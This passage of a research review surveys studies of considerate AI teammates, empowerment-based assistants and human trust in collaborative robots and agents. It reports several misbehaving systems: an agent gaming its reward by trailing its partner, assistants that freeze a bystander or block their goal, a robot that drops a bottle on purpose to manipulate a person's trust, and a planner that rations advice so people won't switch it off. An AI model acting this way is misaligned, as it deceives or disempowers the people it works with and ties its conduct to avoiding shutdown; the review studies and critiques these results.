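The thresholds follow from the scores. The AI loses 1 point by returning the key and saves its partner 90, which is worthwhile if the AI gives its partner's points more than 1/90 of the weight it gives its own. The AI loses 8 points by letting the partner go first and saves the partner 8, which is worthwhile only if it gives the partner's points more weight than its own.

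One extra step therefore improves the total by 89 points, so consideration greatly helps the team in this case. But the egocentric AI in this comparison maximises only its own score. An AI that maximised the total would have α₂ = 1, so it would count as considerate and do exactly as well as the other considerate AIs.

The example also shows that the formula lets the AI override a claim when its own gain is large enough. Suppose the partner is already walking towards the key. With a weight of 0.5, the AI would still take the key first, because it saves 8 points for itself and counts its partner's loss of 8 as only 4. But a large weight on one person's wishes can harm somebody else. In another example, three agents walk to the same exit, and one of them loses 20 points whenever someone crosses its garden. With a weight of 1 on the garden's owner, the AI takes the longer way round. If the weight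 is 10, each trespass counts as 200 points, so the AI gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to go the long way too.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, illustrate the same idea with a robot cook in a student kitchen, which should clean up after itself and not finish the milk if others may need it. They also give a version of the final reward that counts which tasks others can still begin:

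r = α₁·r₁ + γ·α₂·Σ P(I)·[s′ is in I]

I is the set of states from which someone could start a particular task, and the bracket is 1 if s′ is one of them and 0 if not. This version comes closer to protecting a person's claim to a task. If the task is to catch target A and the AI has already caught it, nobody can start that task any more, so the AI doesn't get the reward. Under the original formula, the AI might lose nothing by making the same catch, because V doesn't fall if the designer has assumed that the person values the team's points no matter who earns them.

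So these formulas make an AI considerate only to the extent that the designer's picture of what other people want is accurate, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how an AI would acquire a realistic one. They tested the method only with simulated partners that follow fixed policies. They also point out that an AI that expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind may do better by never finishing. They prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, one of which is that every step lowers the AI's reward.

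### Rewarding only the difference the AI makes

In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent studied a harder version of the problem, with real players and a game that expert teams play for hours. In the game, *Honor of Kings*, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy a crystal in each other's base. The researchers asked 30 experienced players what they want from a match. Winning was in the top five, but a high "most valuable player" score got more votes. Players also wanted to take part in fights, have highlight moments such as double kills, and collect resources.

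It seems natural to add the person's reward for these four goals to the AI's reward for winning:

J = V + α·V_H

V is the expected reward for the task, V_H is the person's expected reward for their own goals, and α sets the balance between them. But people achieve many of their goals without help. Suppose a player has a 90% chance of winning a duel whatever the AI does. If the AI is nearby when the player wins, training may credit it with the win and so teach it to stand nearby.

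Something similar happened in simulated games when Gao and colleagues trained one agent on the plain sum. The agent followed its partner around for the whole match, which raised the partner's participation and highlights, but the team won far fewer games.

Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Human Gain, subtracts what the person would have achieved anyway. The gain from taking action a in state s is:

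Δ(s, a) = E[G_H | s, a] − V₀(s)

G_H is the person's total reward for their own goals from that point on, and V₀(s) is the baseline. In the duel, standing nearby has a gain of zero. Holding off a second enemy raises the player's chance of winning from 90% to 100%, a gain of a tenth of a win.

Training has two stages:

1. The researchers freeze the original agent, let it play alongside a stand-in for the person, and train a network to predict how well the stand-in achieves its goals from each state. This gives V₀.
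2. They freeze V₀ and train the agent on its original reward plus α times a term for the gain. A second network learns how large a positive gain to expect in each state, and the agent gets extra credit for doing better than that. Half of the games have only agents in the team, so that the agent doesn't forget how to win.

The baseline is what the person achieves beside the original agent, rather than unaided, which is more useful to a designer who wants to know whether the new agent is better. But the baseline may not be what causes the improvement. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that subtracting a number that depends only on the state doesn't change, on average, what the agent learns. The improvement may instead come from steadier training, or from the method's attempt to filter out actions that bring no gain.

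### What 30 players thought of it

The original agent, Wukong, plays at the level of the top 1% of players. It was trained only to win, in teams made up entirely of agents, and is by far the strongest performance-maximising agent that any of these studies uses for comparison. Of the 30 participants, 15 were in the top 1% of players and 15 in the top 30%. Each played 20 matches with four agents as teammates and didn't know which kind of agent they had. The opponents were always four Wukong agents and the stand-in.

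| Measure | Top 1%, with Wukong | Top 1%, with the new agent | Top 30%, with Wukong | Top 30%, with the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| "Most valuable player" score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.1 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.3 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.8 |

Players achieved more of their own goals with the new agent, and those in the top 30% even did better on all four than the top players did with Wukong. But they also won less often. The percentages fit 150 matches in each column, which would mean 129 wins out of 300 with Wukong and 115 out of 300 with the new agent. The margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the drop of nearly five could be chance. However, the new agent also won slightly less often in simulated games, with 10,000 matches per agent, and Gao and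 colleagues regard some loss as unavoidable, so the considerate partner probably did make the team win somewhat less often.

People still preferred the new agent. After each match they rated their teammates from 1 to 5, and it got higher ratings for sensible behaviour, helping them achieve their goals, the gaming experience and overall. One of the top players wrote that it "frequently helps me do what I want to do".

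This supports the idea that people will accept a somewhat less successful team for a partner that serves their aims. It is weaker evidence that they dislike intrusion, because the new agent differed from Wukong in many ways. It followed people more, protected them, and joined their fights. In one match it left a monster for the player to kill, where Wukong competed for the kill. This could be mistaken for respecting a claim, because resources were one of the goals in the agent's reward, which gave it a reason to leave monsters to players whether or not they had set out to kill them. A player who wanted the agent to kill the monster while they defended a tower might find the same behaviour unhelpful.

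Designers can also limit how much this help hurts the team's chances of winning. In one variant, the agent helps its partner only when it estimates that those chances are above a threshold, and otherwise plays to win. In simulation, raising the threshold led to more wins and less help. This resembles the cost rule in that the agent gives way when doing so sacrifices little, but the agent judges this from the state of the whole match, not from the particular task.

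### Completing only what is predictable

Both of these methods need a list of what the person wants. Another approach is to preserve the person's control over what happens next, whatever they turn out to want. Empowerment measures that control as the mutual information between a person's actions and the state that follows, which is how much one would learn about the outcome from knowing the action. Suppose someone in a grid is equally likely to step in any of four directions, and each step leads to a different square. Anyone who knows the step then knows which of the four squares the person ends up in, so the person's empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If boxes block all four sides, every attempt leaves the person in the same square, and their empowerment is zero.

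Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply this to an assistant that suggests code while a programmer types. The programmer can press a key to accept a suggestion or keep typing. Such assistants often get the first few words right and then start on a function the programmer didn't intend. Ellis and colleagues argue that typing entirely predictable code has little influence on how the program turns out, so an assistant should write the predictable parts and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

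Their method, Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks how much of the remaining text an assistant should have suggested there. It picks the longest continuation that meets this condition:

−log₂ π̂(continuation | text so far) < η

π̂ is the probability that a language model gives to the whole continuation, and η is a threshold that the researchers choose. The condition is the same as requiring a probability above 2 to the power −η. The researchers then train the assistant to produce the chosen continuation and stop. They need no ratings from people, only existing programs. The model that supplies the probabilities sees only the code so far and not the problem the programmer is trying to solve, so it can't treat a choice as obvious just because it knows the answer.

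In an invented example, someone has typed the beginning of a loop, "for i in range(". Their finished program continues as follows:

| Next piece of text | Its probability | Probability of the whole continuation | −log₂ of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| ): | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| new line | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| total | 0.20 | 0.18 | 2.44 |
| += | 0.70 | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| nums | 0.40 | 0.05 | 4.28 |

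Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 in their simulations, which requires the continuation to have a probability of at least about 80%. At that setting, the assistant learns to finish the line and stop, because what goes inside the loop is up to the programmer. In their study with people, they used η = 4, which lowers the minimum to 1/16, or about 6%. The assistant would then learn to go on to "total +=", past the point where the programmer's decision begins. A pilot study led them to this looser setting, which suggests that people don't want an assistant that stops whenever it is slightly unsure.

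Uncertainty about what someone will type next only approximates their empowerment. It sets an upper limit on how much their typing can influence the program, so predictable text must have low empowerment, but unpredictable text can too. For example, whether a programmer calls a variable "total" or "result" is hard to guess but makes no difference to how the program runs.

### The study with programmers, and the simulations

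Eighteen people each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants. Neither they nor the researchers knew which assistant came first. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small language model. One had Empower training, while the other had no extra training, but the researchers limited its suggestions to 20 tokens, or pieces of text.

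Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) thought they would enjoy the Empower assistant more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.031. Eleven thought its suggestions were more relevant, but a split that close could easily be due to chance.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
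| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Empower made 38% fewer suggestions than the untrained model, and its acceptance rate was 31% higher. But people rejected or ignored more than nine out of ten suggestions from both assistants, and they accepted more in total from the untrained model, about 21 per person against 17. The assistants differed most clearly in how much text they put on the screen. Multiplying the averages gives about 9,000 characters per person for Empower and 27,000 for the untrained model. People may have preferred Empower because it interrupted less, and an assistant that just made fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased them as much.

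Other evidence makes this plausible. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), Al Awad and colleagues raised the acceptance rate for code suggestions from 4.9% to 18.6% by using feedback to delay them. That is a much larger relative increase than Empower's.

Ellis and colleagues report what people preferred, accepted and deleted, but not whether they solved more problems with Empower. They measure performance in simulations, where a larger language model plays the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and then adding some code of its own. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test with Empower and with the best of the other assistants, which included untrained models and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

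| Simulated programmer | Assistant's model | Empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion | 17.8% | 10.1% |
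| Gemma 3, 27 billion | Qwen3, 14 billion | 17.0% | 10.1% |

Empower came first in all six comparisons, although its two-percentage-point lead in the second row is within the margin of error. The paper's abstract gives an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned assistant. In the tables, the gain over the assistant trained to write 20 tokens at a time ranges from 31% to 191%, so the abstract's figure is for the best case.

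The results don't include the simulated programmer working alone. These programmers are larger models than their assistants, so Empower may have come out ahead partly because its suggestions did less damage. The alternatives also didn't include a strong performance-maximiser, meaning a capable model that writes the whole program itself. Empower makes a better assistant out of a small model, but it is unclear whether considerate assistance can match an AI that takes over.

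### Predictable work can still be claimed work

A programmer can reject anything Empower suggests, so its suggestions can annoy but can't take over a task. But Ellis and colleagues hope to extend the method to agents that act. Such an agent would work out when the person is about to do something predictable and do it for them. In the target game, a person's next action is most predictable after they click on a target, so the agent would go straight for that target. Ignorant does this, and most people disliked it.

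The method works for code because the predictable parts are mostly dull. In other work, people may want to do a predictable task themselves because they enjoy it, are practising it, or have already put effort into it. For example, someone who has written thirteen lines of a sonnet would probably still like to write the last one, even though its rhyme is fairly predictable.

Training on people's ratings may not correct such errors. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a reply and which developers use to train assistants, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit replies that take over someone's judgement. The model sometimes favoured such replies even when better ones were available. The paper suggests that ratings capture how satisfied people are at that moment, and that developers should add empowerment as a separate training signal.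 If people sometimes welcome an AI that decides for them, a dislike of intrusion can't be universal.

### Empowering one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves its user may get in a colleague's way. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated this in a grid five squares wide, with a user, a bystander and an assistant that moves boxes. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They measured the bystander's empowerment over three steps and compared it with the level when the assistant acted at random. The table shows in how many of 100 random layouts the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant.

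| What the assistant can do | Trained for the user's empowerment | Trained for the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In others, it froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistants learned this because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment calculation assumes that the bystander moves at random, so assistants trained with it had less to gain from stopping them.

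When the researchers trained an assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of the 106 layouts where the earlier assistant had reduced it, and did not change significantly in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. This is the same choice as setting the caring coefficients, and Yang and colleagues see no obviously right answer to whose interests should count for more. An assistant that is considerate to one member of a team could therefore intrude on the others.

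### Holding back to avoid being switched off

An AI can also learn to hold back when its reward contains nothing about people's wishes, provided that people can stop listening to it. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model an assistant that offers advice on a series of decisions and gets a reward whenever the person decides correctly. At each step the person follows the advice with probability θ, which stands for how engaged they are with the assistant. Otherwise they ignore it and decide alone. Their engagement then changes:

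- After advice they didn't need, θ falls to (1 − η)θ.
- After advice that prevented a mistake, or after any mistake of their own, θ rises to θ + η(1 − θ).
- If the assistant stays silent and they get it right, θ stays the same.

In this model η is the speed at which people change their minds, and Steyvers and Mayer set it to 0.3. They assume that the person is always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and that the advice is never wrong. If the person starts fully engaged and the assistant gives three pieces of advice in a familiar situation, engagement falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.49, then 0.34. The person will then get an unfamiliar decision right with probability 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.3, or about 54%. If the assistant had given no advice until that decision, the probability would be 100%.

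The assistant can't observe θ, so it has to estimate θ from what the person does and plan ahead. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard framework for planning when part of the situation is hidden. In an example with 100 decisions, people with the planning assistant got 91% right, compared with 85% when advice was always on and 77% when it was always off. In a broader set of simulations with the same settings, the figures were 87%, 84% and 65%. Planning was no better than constant advice when people were right 80% of the time or less in familiar situations, because they then needed advice everywhere.

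All of this depends on whether people really behave this way. In *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication*, Mayer and Steyvers (2025) had 198 people judge which column of a moving grid produced the most black squares, in 40 trials of varying difficulty. Some had no AI, some could ask the AI for help, and the rest got AI pop-ups on every trial, on a random half of the trials, or on the hardest half. The AI was right 80% of the time. The researchers deliberately made the pop-ups annoying by making people wait six seconds after each one before they could answer.

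People tended to turn the AI off after many recent pop-ups and back on when the trials were hard. They relied on its advice too much in easy trials and too little in hard ones. People with the AI gave fewer correct answers per minute than people without it, although they would have been more productive if they had used it optimally.

Mayer (2026), in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, uses results of this kind to model when people switch an assistant off and on again, and builds that model into the assistant's planner. Before offering advice, the planner can weigh how much it would help against the risk that the person will turn the assistant off. In the experiment behind the model, advice that seemed irrelevant could prompt people to turn the AI off, and they were slow to turn it back on even when it would clearly have helped. A few unnecessary interruptions can therefore set a team back by much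 more than the seconds they waste, because the team also loses useful advice later.

In a 2025 talk abstract from UC Irvine, Mayer concludes that waiting for people to ask for help doesn't work if they misjudge when they need it. Mayer suggests that it may be better for an assistant to offer help, as long as it doesn't offer so often that people shut it off.

The planner is considerate only because that leads to more correct decisions, which is what it is rewarded for. It withholds advice because the person could otherwise stop listening. If people couldn't switch the AI off or ignore it, the planner would have no reason to hold back. It also doesn't track whether the person has claimed a task. It would interrupt someone who badly wanted to solve a hard problem alone, because its advice helps most on hard problems.

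### Partners that predict or imitate people

Some of the newest partners have no separate reward for the person. They get out of people's way because that earns the team more. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an AI for *Overcooked* that predicts what its partner will do next. When a soup is ready and the AI expects the person to deliver it, the AI prepares onions for the next pot. With real people, this AI had the highest average reward in all five kitchens, ahead of a version without predictions and a version whose predictions guided its actions less directly.

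The improvement is evidence that considering a person's plans can raise a team's score, as one would expect from the cost rule. But the two rivals are weakened versions of the same AI rather than the strongest available partners. Since the AI's aim is the team's reward, it should leave a delivery to the person only when that earns the team more. If the person were slow, the AI would have a reason to deliver the soup itself.

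Training an AI alongside a human-like partner is another way to make it fit in with people. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 62 students herd cows into a circle with one of three AI partners. The first followed simple rules derived from how people herd, and prioritized cows close to it and far from the person. The second learned by self-play, and the third learned with the same reward but alongside the rule-based partner.

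The researchers compared each partner's choices and routes with those of pairs of people playing the same game. The rule-based partner was the most human-like and the self-play partner the least. Learning beside a human-like partner therefore made a partner more human-like, but still less so than following a few hand-written rules. This favours partners like Omit, at least in simple games. The study didn't measure which partner people preferred or how well the teams scored. A human-like partner may also be inconsiderate, since people can chase a cow that someone else is after.

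The *Overcooked* task in *NestRL* (2026), which 25 people played, is the most direct attempt to make the score depend on what a person has claimed. The AI may favour a different recipe from the person, but the pair succeeds only if they deliver the one that contains the ingredient the person picked up. Picking up an onion is therefore a visible claim on the choice of dish, and an AI that ignores it fails. The rule doesn't guarantee the person a part in the cooking, though, because the pair would also succeed if the AI took over and delivered the chosen dish by itself.

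## Experiments that measured trust

A person can dislike working with a partner and still trust it to get the job done. Players in the target game may have felt this way about Ignorant, but nobody asked them about trust. The Hanabi researchers did ask about trust, but they included the answers in a single teamwork rating. Other researchers have measured trust while varying how far a robot or an AI agent acts on its own, though few of them set out to study intrusion.

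### How researchers measure trust

In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trust and reliance (which they call "trusting behaviour") from trustworthiness, which is whether an AI deserves trust. A questionnaire can measure trust, but measuring reliance requires a task in which people can hand over work or take it back.

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) measured both. A robot arm cleared three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and pick the object up themselves. People also answered four questions from an older questionnaire by Muir: how well they could predict the robot's behaviour, how far they could count on it to do its job, how much faith they had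 that it would cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trusted it overall. Their answers were averaged to give a trust score from 1 to 7.

The team's points depend on what happens to each object:

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

If the robot succeeds with probability p, letting it take the glass is worth 3p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. For the can, p has to be above 67%. For a bottle, any p above zero is enough, because dropping one loses no points. So someone working with a robot that succeeds 60% of the time should let it take the bottles but not the glass, and trusting it with everything is too much trust. People can also trust a robot too little. In one of the team's studies, the robot could handle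 every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving the glass.

### A robot that plans around trust

Chen and colleagues wanted the robot to take such misjudgements into account. From the answers of 222 people, they estimated how trust changes after each object:

θ′ = α·θ + β + noise

Here θ is the person's trust before the robot's move and θ′ is their trust afterwards. The numbers α and β depend on whether the robot succeeded, failed or lost the object to the person. The robot can't observe θ, so it estimates the person's trust from whether they step in. It chooses the order of objects that should earn the team the most points over the whole task.

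When the robot always succeeds, the plan that accounts for trust starts with the bottles and leaves the glass until trust is high. A short-sighted plan starts with the glass because it is worth the most, and people with little trust in the robot step in. In tests with 201 people online and 20 beside a real robot arm, participants stepped in significantly less often with the plan that accounted for trust.

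When the robot is likely to break the glass, its best plan can be to drop a bottle on purpose. This gives up one point, but it may persuade an overly trusting person to take over the glass and so avoid losing nine. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising trust doesn't always produce the best performance. However, a person who discovered the trick might well trust the robot less. A robot that could speak, unlike this arm, could just warn people about the glass.

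Chen and colleagues' model can't show whether intrusion affects trust, because they assume that trust depends mainly on how able the robot seems, and because the robot never takes an object that a person has started on. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes a later planner that also links trust to the robot's performance and to people's decisions to take over.

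### A robot that overrides a person's choice

An earlier experiment with 51 people comes closest to testing intrusion and trust. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, had people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to two bottles. Each participant began by choosing which bottle the arm should pick up first. The researchers then made the other bottle the better choice, worth 11 points to the robot's planner instead of 10.

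Participants worked with one of three robots, three times each:

- The fixed robot always went to the better bottle and ignored the joystick.
- The obedient robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and went there.
- The adaptive robot steered towards the better bottle but gave way to people who insisted on theirs.

Only the arm can move anything, so an adaptive robot rewarded only for the task could ignore the person's joystick. To give it a reason to yield, Nikolaidis and colleagues subtract up to 0.32 points for every step on which the robot and the person seem to be heading for different bottles. The better bottle is worth only one extra point, so roughly three steps of clear disagreement cancel the gain. The robot keeps estimating how readily the person changes their mind, and keeps heading for the better bottle only if it predicts that they will switch soon enough.

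It persuaded 12 of the 16 people who worked with it to go to the robot's bottle at least once, and nine went there in the last round. With the obedient robot, 15 of 17 people stuck to their own bottle throughout. The fixed robot therefore had the best task scores, followed by the adaptive one and then the obedient one, and the differences were significant.

Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the robot "to do the right thing at the right time" and how trustworthy it was. The adaptive robot averaged 3.94, significantly more than the fixed robot (p = 0.010). The obedient robot scored highest, but its lead over the adaptive robot was not significant. With only 16 or 17 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of trust from being steered.

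People trusted the highest-performing robot least, apparently because it overrode their choice, but two details of the experiment offer other explanations. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people with the obedient and adaptive robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't mention giving this warning to people with the fixed robot, who may have concluded that the joystick was broken. The two bottles also stood in symmetrical positions, and the researchers determined which was better, so participants had no obvious way to see that the robot was right. It remains unclear whether people would lose trust in a robot that overrode them and visibly saved a bottle from falling.

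*Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) adapts the method to a robot that people steer through a web page. It repeats the argument that a robot should give way when a person insists on a worse path, because the person may otherwise lose trust in the robot and stop using it.

### Involving people in an agent's work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how giving people more control over an agent affects their trust in it. The study had 248 participants and used an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker language model than those available in 2026. In a simulation, the agent handled six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. It first wrote a plan, then turned each main step into an action.

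One group of participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewording or splitting steps. A second group could check each action, then approve it, comment on it or specify a different one. A third group could do both, and a fourth only watched. For each task, all participants said whether they trusted the plan, and later the execution, to produce a correct outcome.

He et al. counted a person's trust as matching the plan if the person trusted a flawless plan or distrusted a flawed one. They judged trust in the execution the same way, based on its actual result.

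| Measure | Only watched | Checked actions | Edited plans | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust matched the plan's quality | 51% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Trust matched the execution's result | 66% | 65% | 64% | 65% |
| Plan quality (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Correct results | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The second row leaves out tasks where a participant's edits had made the plan worse. Neither kind of involvement significantly changed people's overall trust in the agent or, on average, how well their trust matched its work.

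The 50% in the first row is no better than the score from trusting every plan, since three of the agent's original plans were flawless and three were flawed. People who only watched came close to doing this. Averaged over the tasks, they trusted the flawless plans 87% of the time and the flawed ones 86% of the time. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were so clearly organised that they looked right even when they weren't.

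The measure is slightly unfair to participants because it compares their trust with an expert's grade for the plan, when they were asked whether the plan could produce a correct outcome. The researchers graded the plan for the credit card task as flawed, yet the agent got the right result 78% of the time when people only watched. The plan for the trip to Japan was flawless, but the agent got the right result only 6% of the time because it tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request.

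The effect of people's involvement on the results depended on where the agent had gone wrong. In the currency task, the plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one. People who could edit the plan raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. When they edited the alarm plan, which was already correct, success fell from around 92% to around 79%. Checking the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where success rose to over 20%.

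People who edited plans also reported more mental demand and frustration and were less confident in the plans, while those who checked actions were less confident in the execution. People who only watched were the most confident, although the agent was wrong almost half the time.

These results count against the simple rule that people trust an AI less when it acts alone. But the watchers had never claimed any of the work, so the agent took nothing from them. Trust in the agent also depended heavily on how inclined each person was to trust automated systems in general. The two had a correlation of about 0.70, which accounts for about half of the variation in people's ratings of the agent. Differences this large between people can hide a modest effect of the agent's behaviour when each person sees only one version of that behaviour.

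### Trust in a partner that steers the team

In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Wei Sheng and Rohan Paleja of Purdue University had each person play with three AI partners, which reduces this problem. Like the adaptive robot, their new partner for *Overcooked* steers people, but it doesn't estimate whether they want to be steered.

During training, the AI learns to recognise which of many simulated teams the current game resembles. If p(m) is the probability that it resembles team m, and S(m) is how well that team scored on a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the current game is:

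Q = Σ p(m)·S(m)

The AI gets a bonus whenever Q rises over the next few steps. Suppose two simulated teams have scores of 0.4 and 1. If the game is equally likely to resemble either team's play, Q is the average of their scores, 0.7. If the AI then puts an onion within reach and the pair's play becomes 90% likely to resemble the better team's, Q rises to 0.94, and the bonus is based on the 0.24 increase. In an earlier stage, the AI's simulated teammates also earn rewards for actions that make someone else more likely to follow up with something useful.

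Ten people played alone with each AI, and another 20 played in pairs, with the AI as the third member. Everyone played in three kitchens. Teams with the new AI scored significantly more than teams with either of the other two AIs in two of the six combinations of kitchen and team size. In one of these, a single person and the new AI averaged 251 points, compared with 217 and 174 with the other two.

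After working with a partner in three kitchens, people rated that partner on trust, satisfaction, fluency and the balance of work. The trust questions included whether they felt comfortable depending on the partner, and the balance questions included whether they had to "carry the weight" for the team. The new AI generally did well compared with the other AIs, but people in the larger teams trusted their human teammate more than any AI. Sheng and Paleja conclude that better performance alone won't close this gap in trust.

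Each condition had ten people or pairs, which is too few to rule out that steering reduced trust somewhat. The game also moved forward only after everyone had chosen an action, so the AI couldn't get to a pot first by reacting faster. This made the comparison fairer but removed one of the main ways an AI might take over someone's task.

### What a trust question leaves out

Someone might trust an AI to do its job well and still find it hard to work with. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, developed two questionnaires that could detect this. Both use ratings from 1 to 6.

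The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, covering eight qualities of a good teammate, including making its intentions clear, knowing its limits, behaving reliably and accepting direction. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about whether the person and the partner felt like a team, and how much each contributed and supported the other.

The researchers tested the scales with 409 people: 94 students who played Hanabi, 182 people who checked facts with chatbots, and 133 drivers who rated Tesla's trip planner on cooperativity only. Hanabi players gave human partners an average cooperativity rating of 4.1, a rule-based bot 3.7 and a learned bot 2.4. Among the chatbot users and drivers, cooperativity correlated with the system's perceived trustworthiness at 0.66 on average, so the two share a little under half of their variation. Answers to individual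 statements can show differences that a single trust question would blur. For example, Ignorant would probably score well on reliability and badly on accepting direction.

The scales are less suited to detecting consideration than this suggests. Attig and colleagues dropped a fifteenth statement, about whether the partner could realise that the two had different approaches to the goal, partly because participants weren't confident in answering it, yet this is close to what a considerate partner has to notice. Statements about putting the shared goal first also worked poorly in Hanabi, where the players' goals can't differ. And people rated their own contribution at between 4.5 and 4.7 whichever partner they had, so such ratings may not show whether an AI has left people with enough to do.

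### Does intrusion itself lower trust?

Whether taking over a person's task lowers their trust depends partly on what trust means. Chen and colleagues cite a theory in which trust between people rests on ability, integrity and benevolence, but they set the last two aside because the robot and the person work toward the same result. Most of Muir's questions are also about ability and predictability. A bot that reliably catches every target it goes for, including the person's, could score well on them. Intrusion seems more likely to damage people's belief that a partner will respect their wishes, which these questions barely cover.

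Three experiments from 2026 come closer to this. In the fact-checking study, *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*, Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026) compared four chatbots and measured perceived trustworthiness along with warmth, competence and other qualities. The first chatbot corrected the errors as asked. The second also added sources unasked, and the third also simplified the text, which conflicted with the user's goal. The fourth failed to do what users asked. People thought best of the chatbot that added sources, so they evidently didn't mind an AI doing more than they had asked if it served their goal. The simplifying chatbot both intruded on the text and made the result worse for the user's purpose, so the experiment can't separate dislike of the intrusion from dislike of bad work.

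In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students used one AI agent for several tasks. They trusted it most when it only recommended something (3.95) and least when it drafted an email without the confirmation they wanted (3.10). The missing confirmation may explain the gap, but the email task also differed in its subject and in the consequences of a mistake, and students couldn't undo the agent's action. They might have been just as wary of an agent that asked first.

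*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) holds the quality of the work constant. Participants chose agents that took as much initiative as the user wanted over agents that didn't 88.3% of the time. They also rated their trust in an agent as they read its history over a simulated week. Trust fell when the agent's behaviour didn't match the user's preference, and a return to good behaviour didn't necessarily restore it. This is the best evidence that respecting people's wishes affects trust separately from competence. However, participants read about an agent's behaviour and didn't lose any work of their own, and an agent can go against a preference by doing too little, not only by taking over.

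None of these experiments shows that taking over a claimed task lowers trust when the work is equally good and the person can see that it is. The evidence from the target game is only about liking, but researchers could easily measure trust separately in that game. After playing with Ignorant and Omit, people could rate separately how much they trust each bot to catch valuable targets and to leave their targets alone. They could then choose which bot should play a final round by itself, with their bonus depending on its score. If people who disliked Ignorant still picked it for that round, that would show that they trusted its ability and objected only to having it as a partner.

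## Experiments on help that nobody asked for

An AI can make people uneasy just by offering help they didn't ask for, even without taking over any of their tasks. Help is called proactive if the person didn't ask for it, whether the AI only offers or does the work immediately, and reactive if they did. For example, Empower's code suggestions are all proactive.

Unasked help resembles intrusion because the AI decides for itself to get involved in what the person is doing. But the person may not lose the task. When the AI steals a target in the target game, the person can no longer catch it, whereas someone who receives an unrequested draft can delete it and carry on. If people mind this kind of help too, losing the task can't be the only thing that bothers them.

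### How help can feel like criticism

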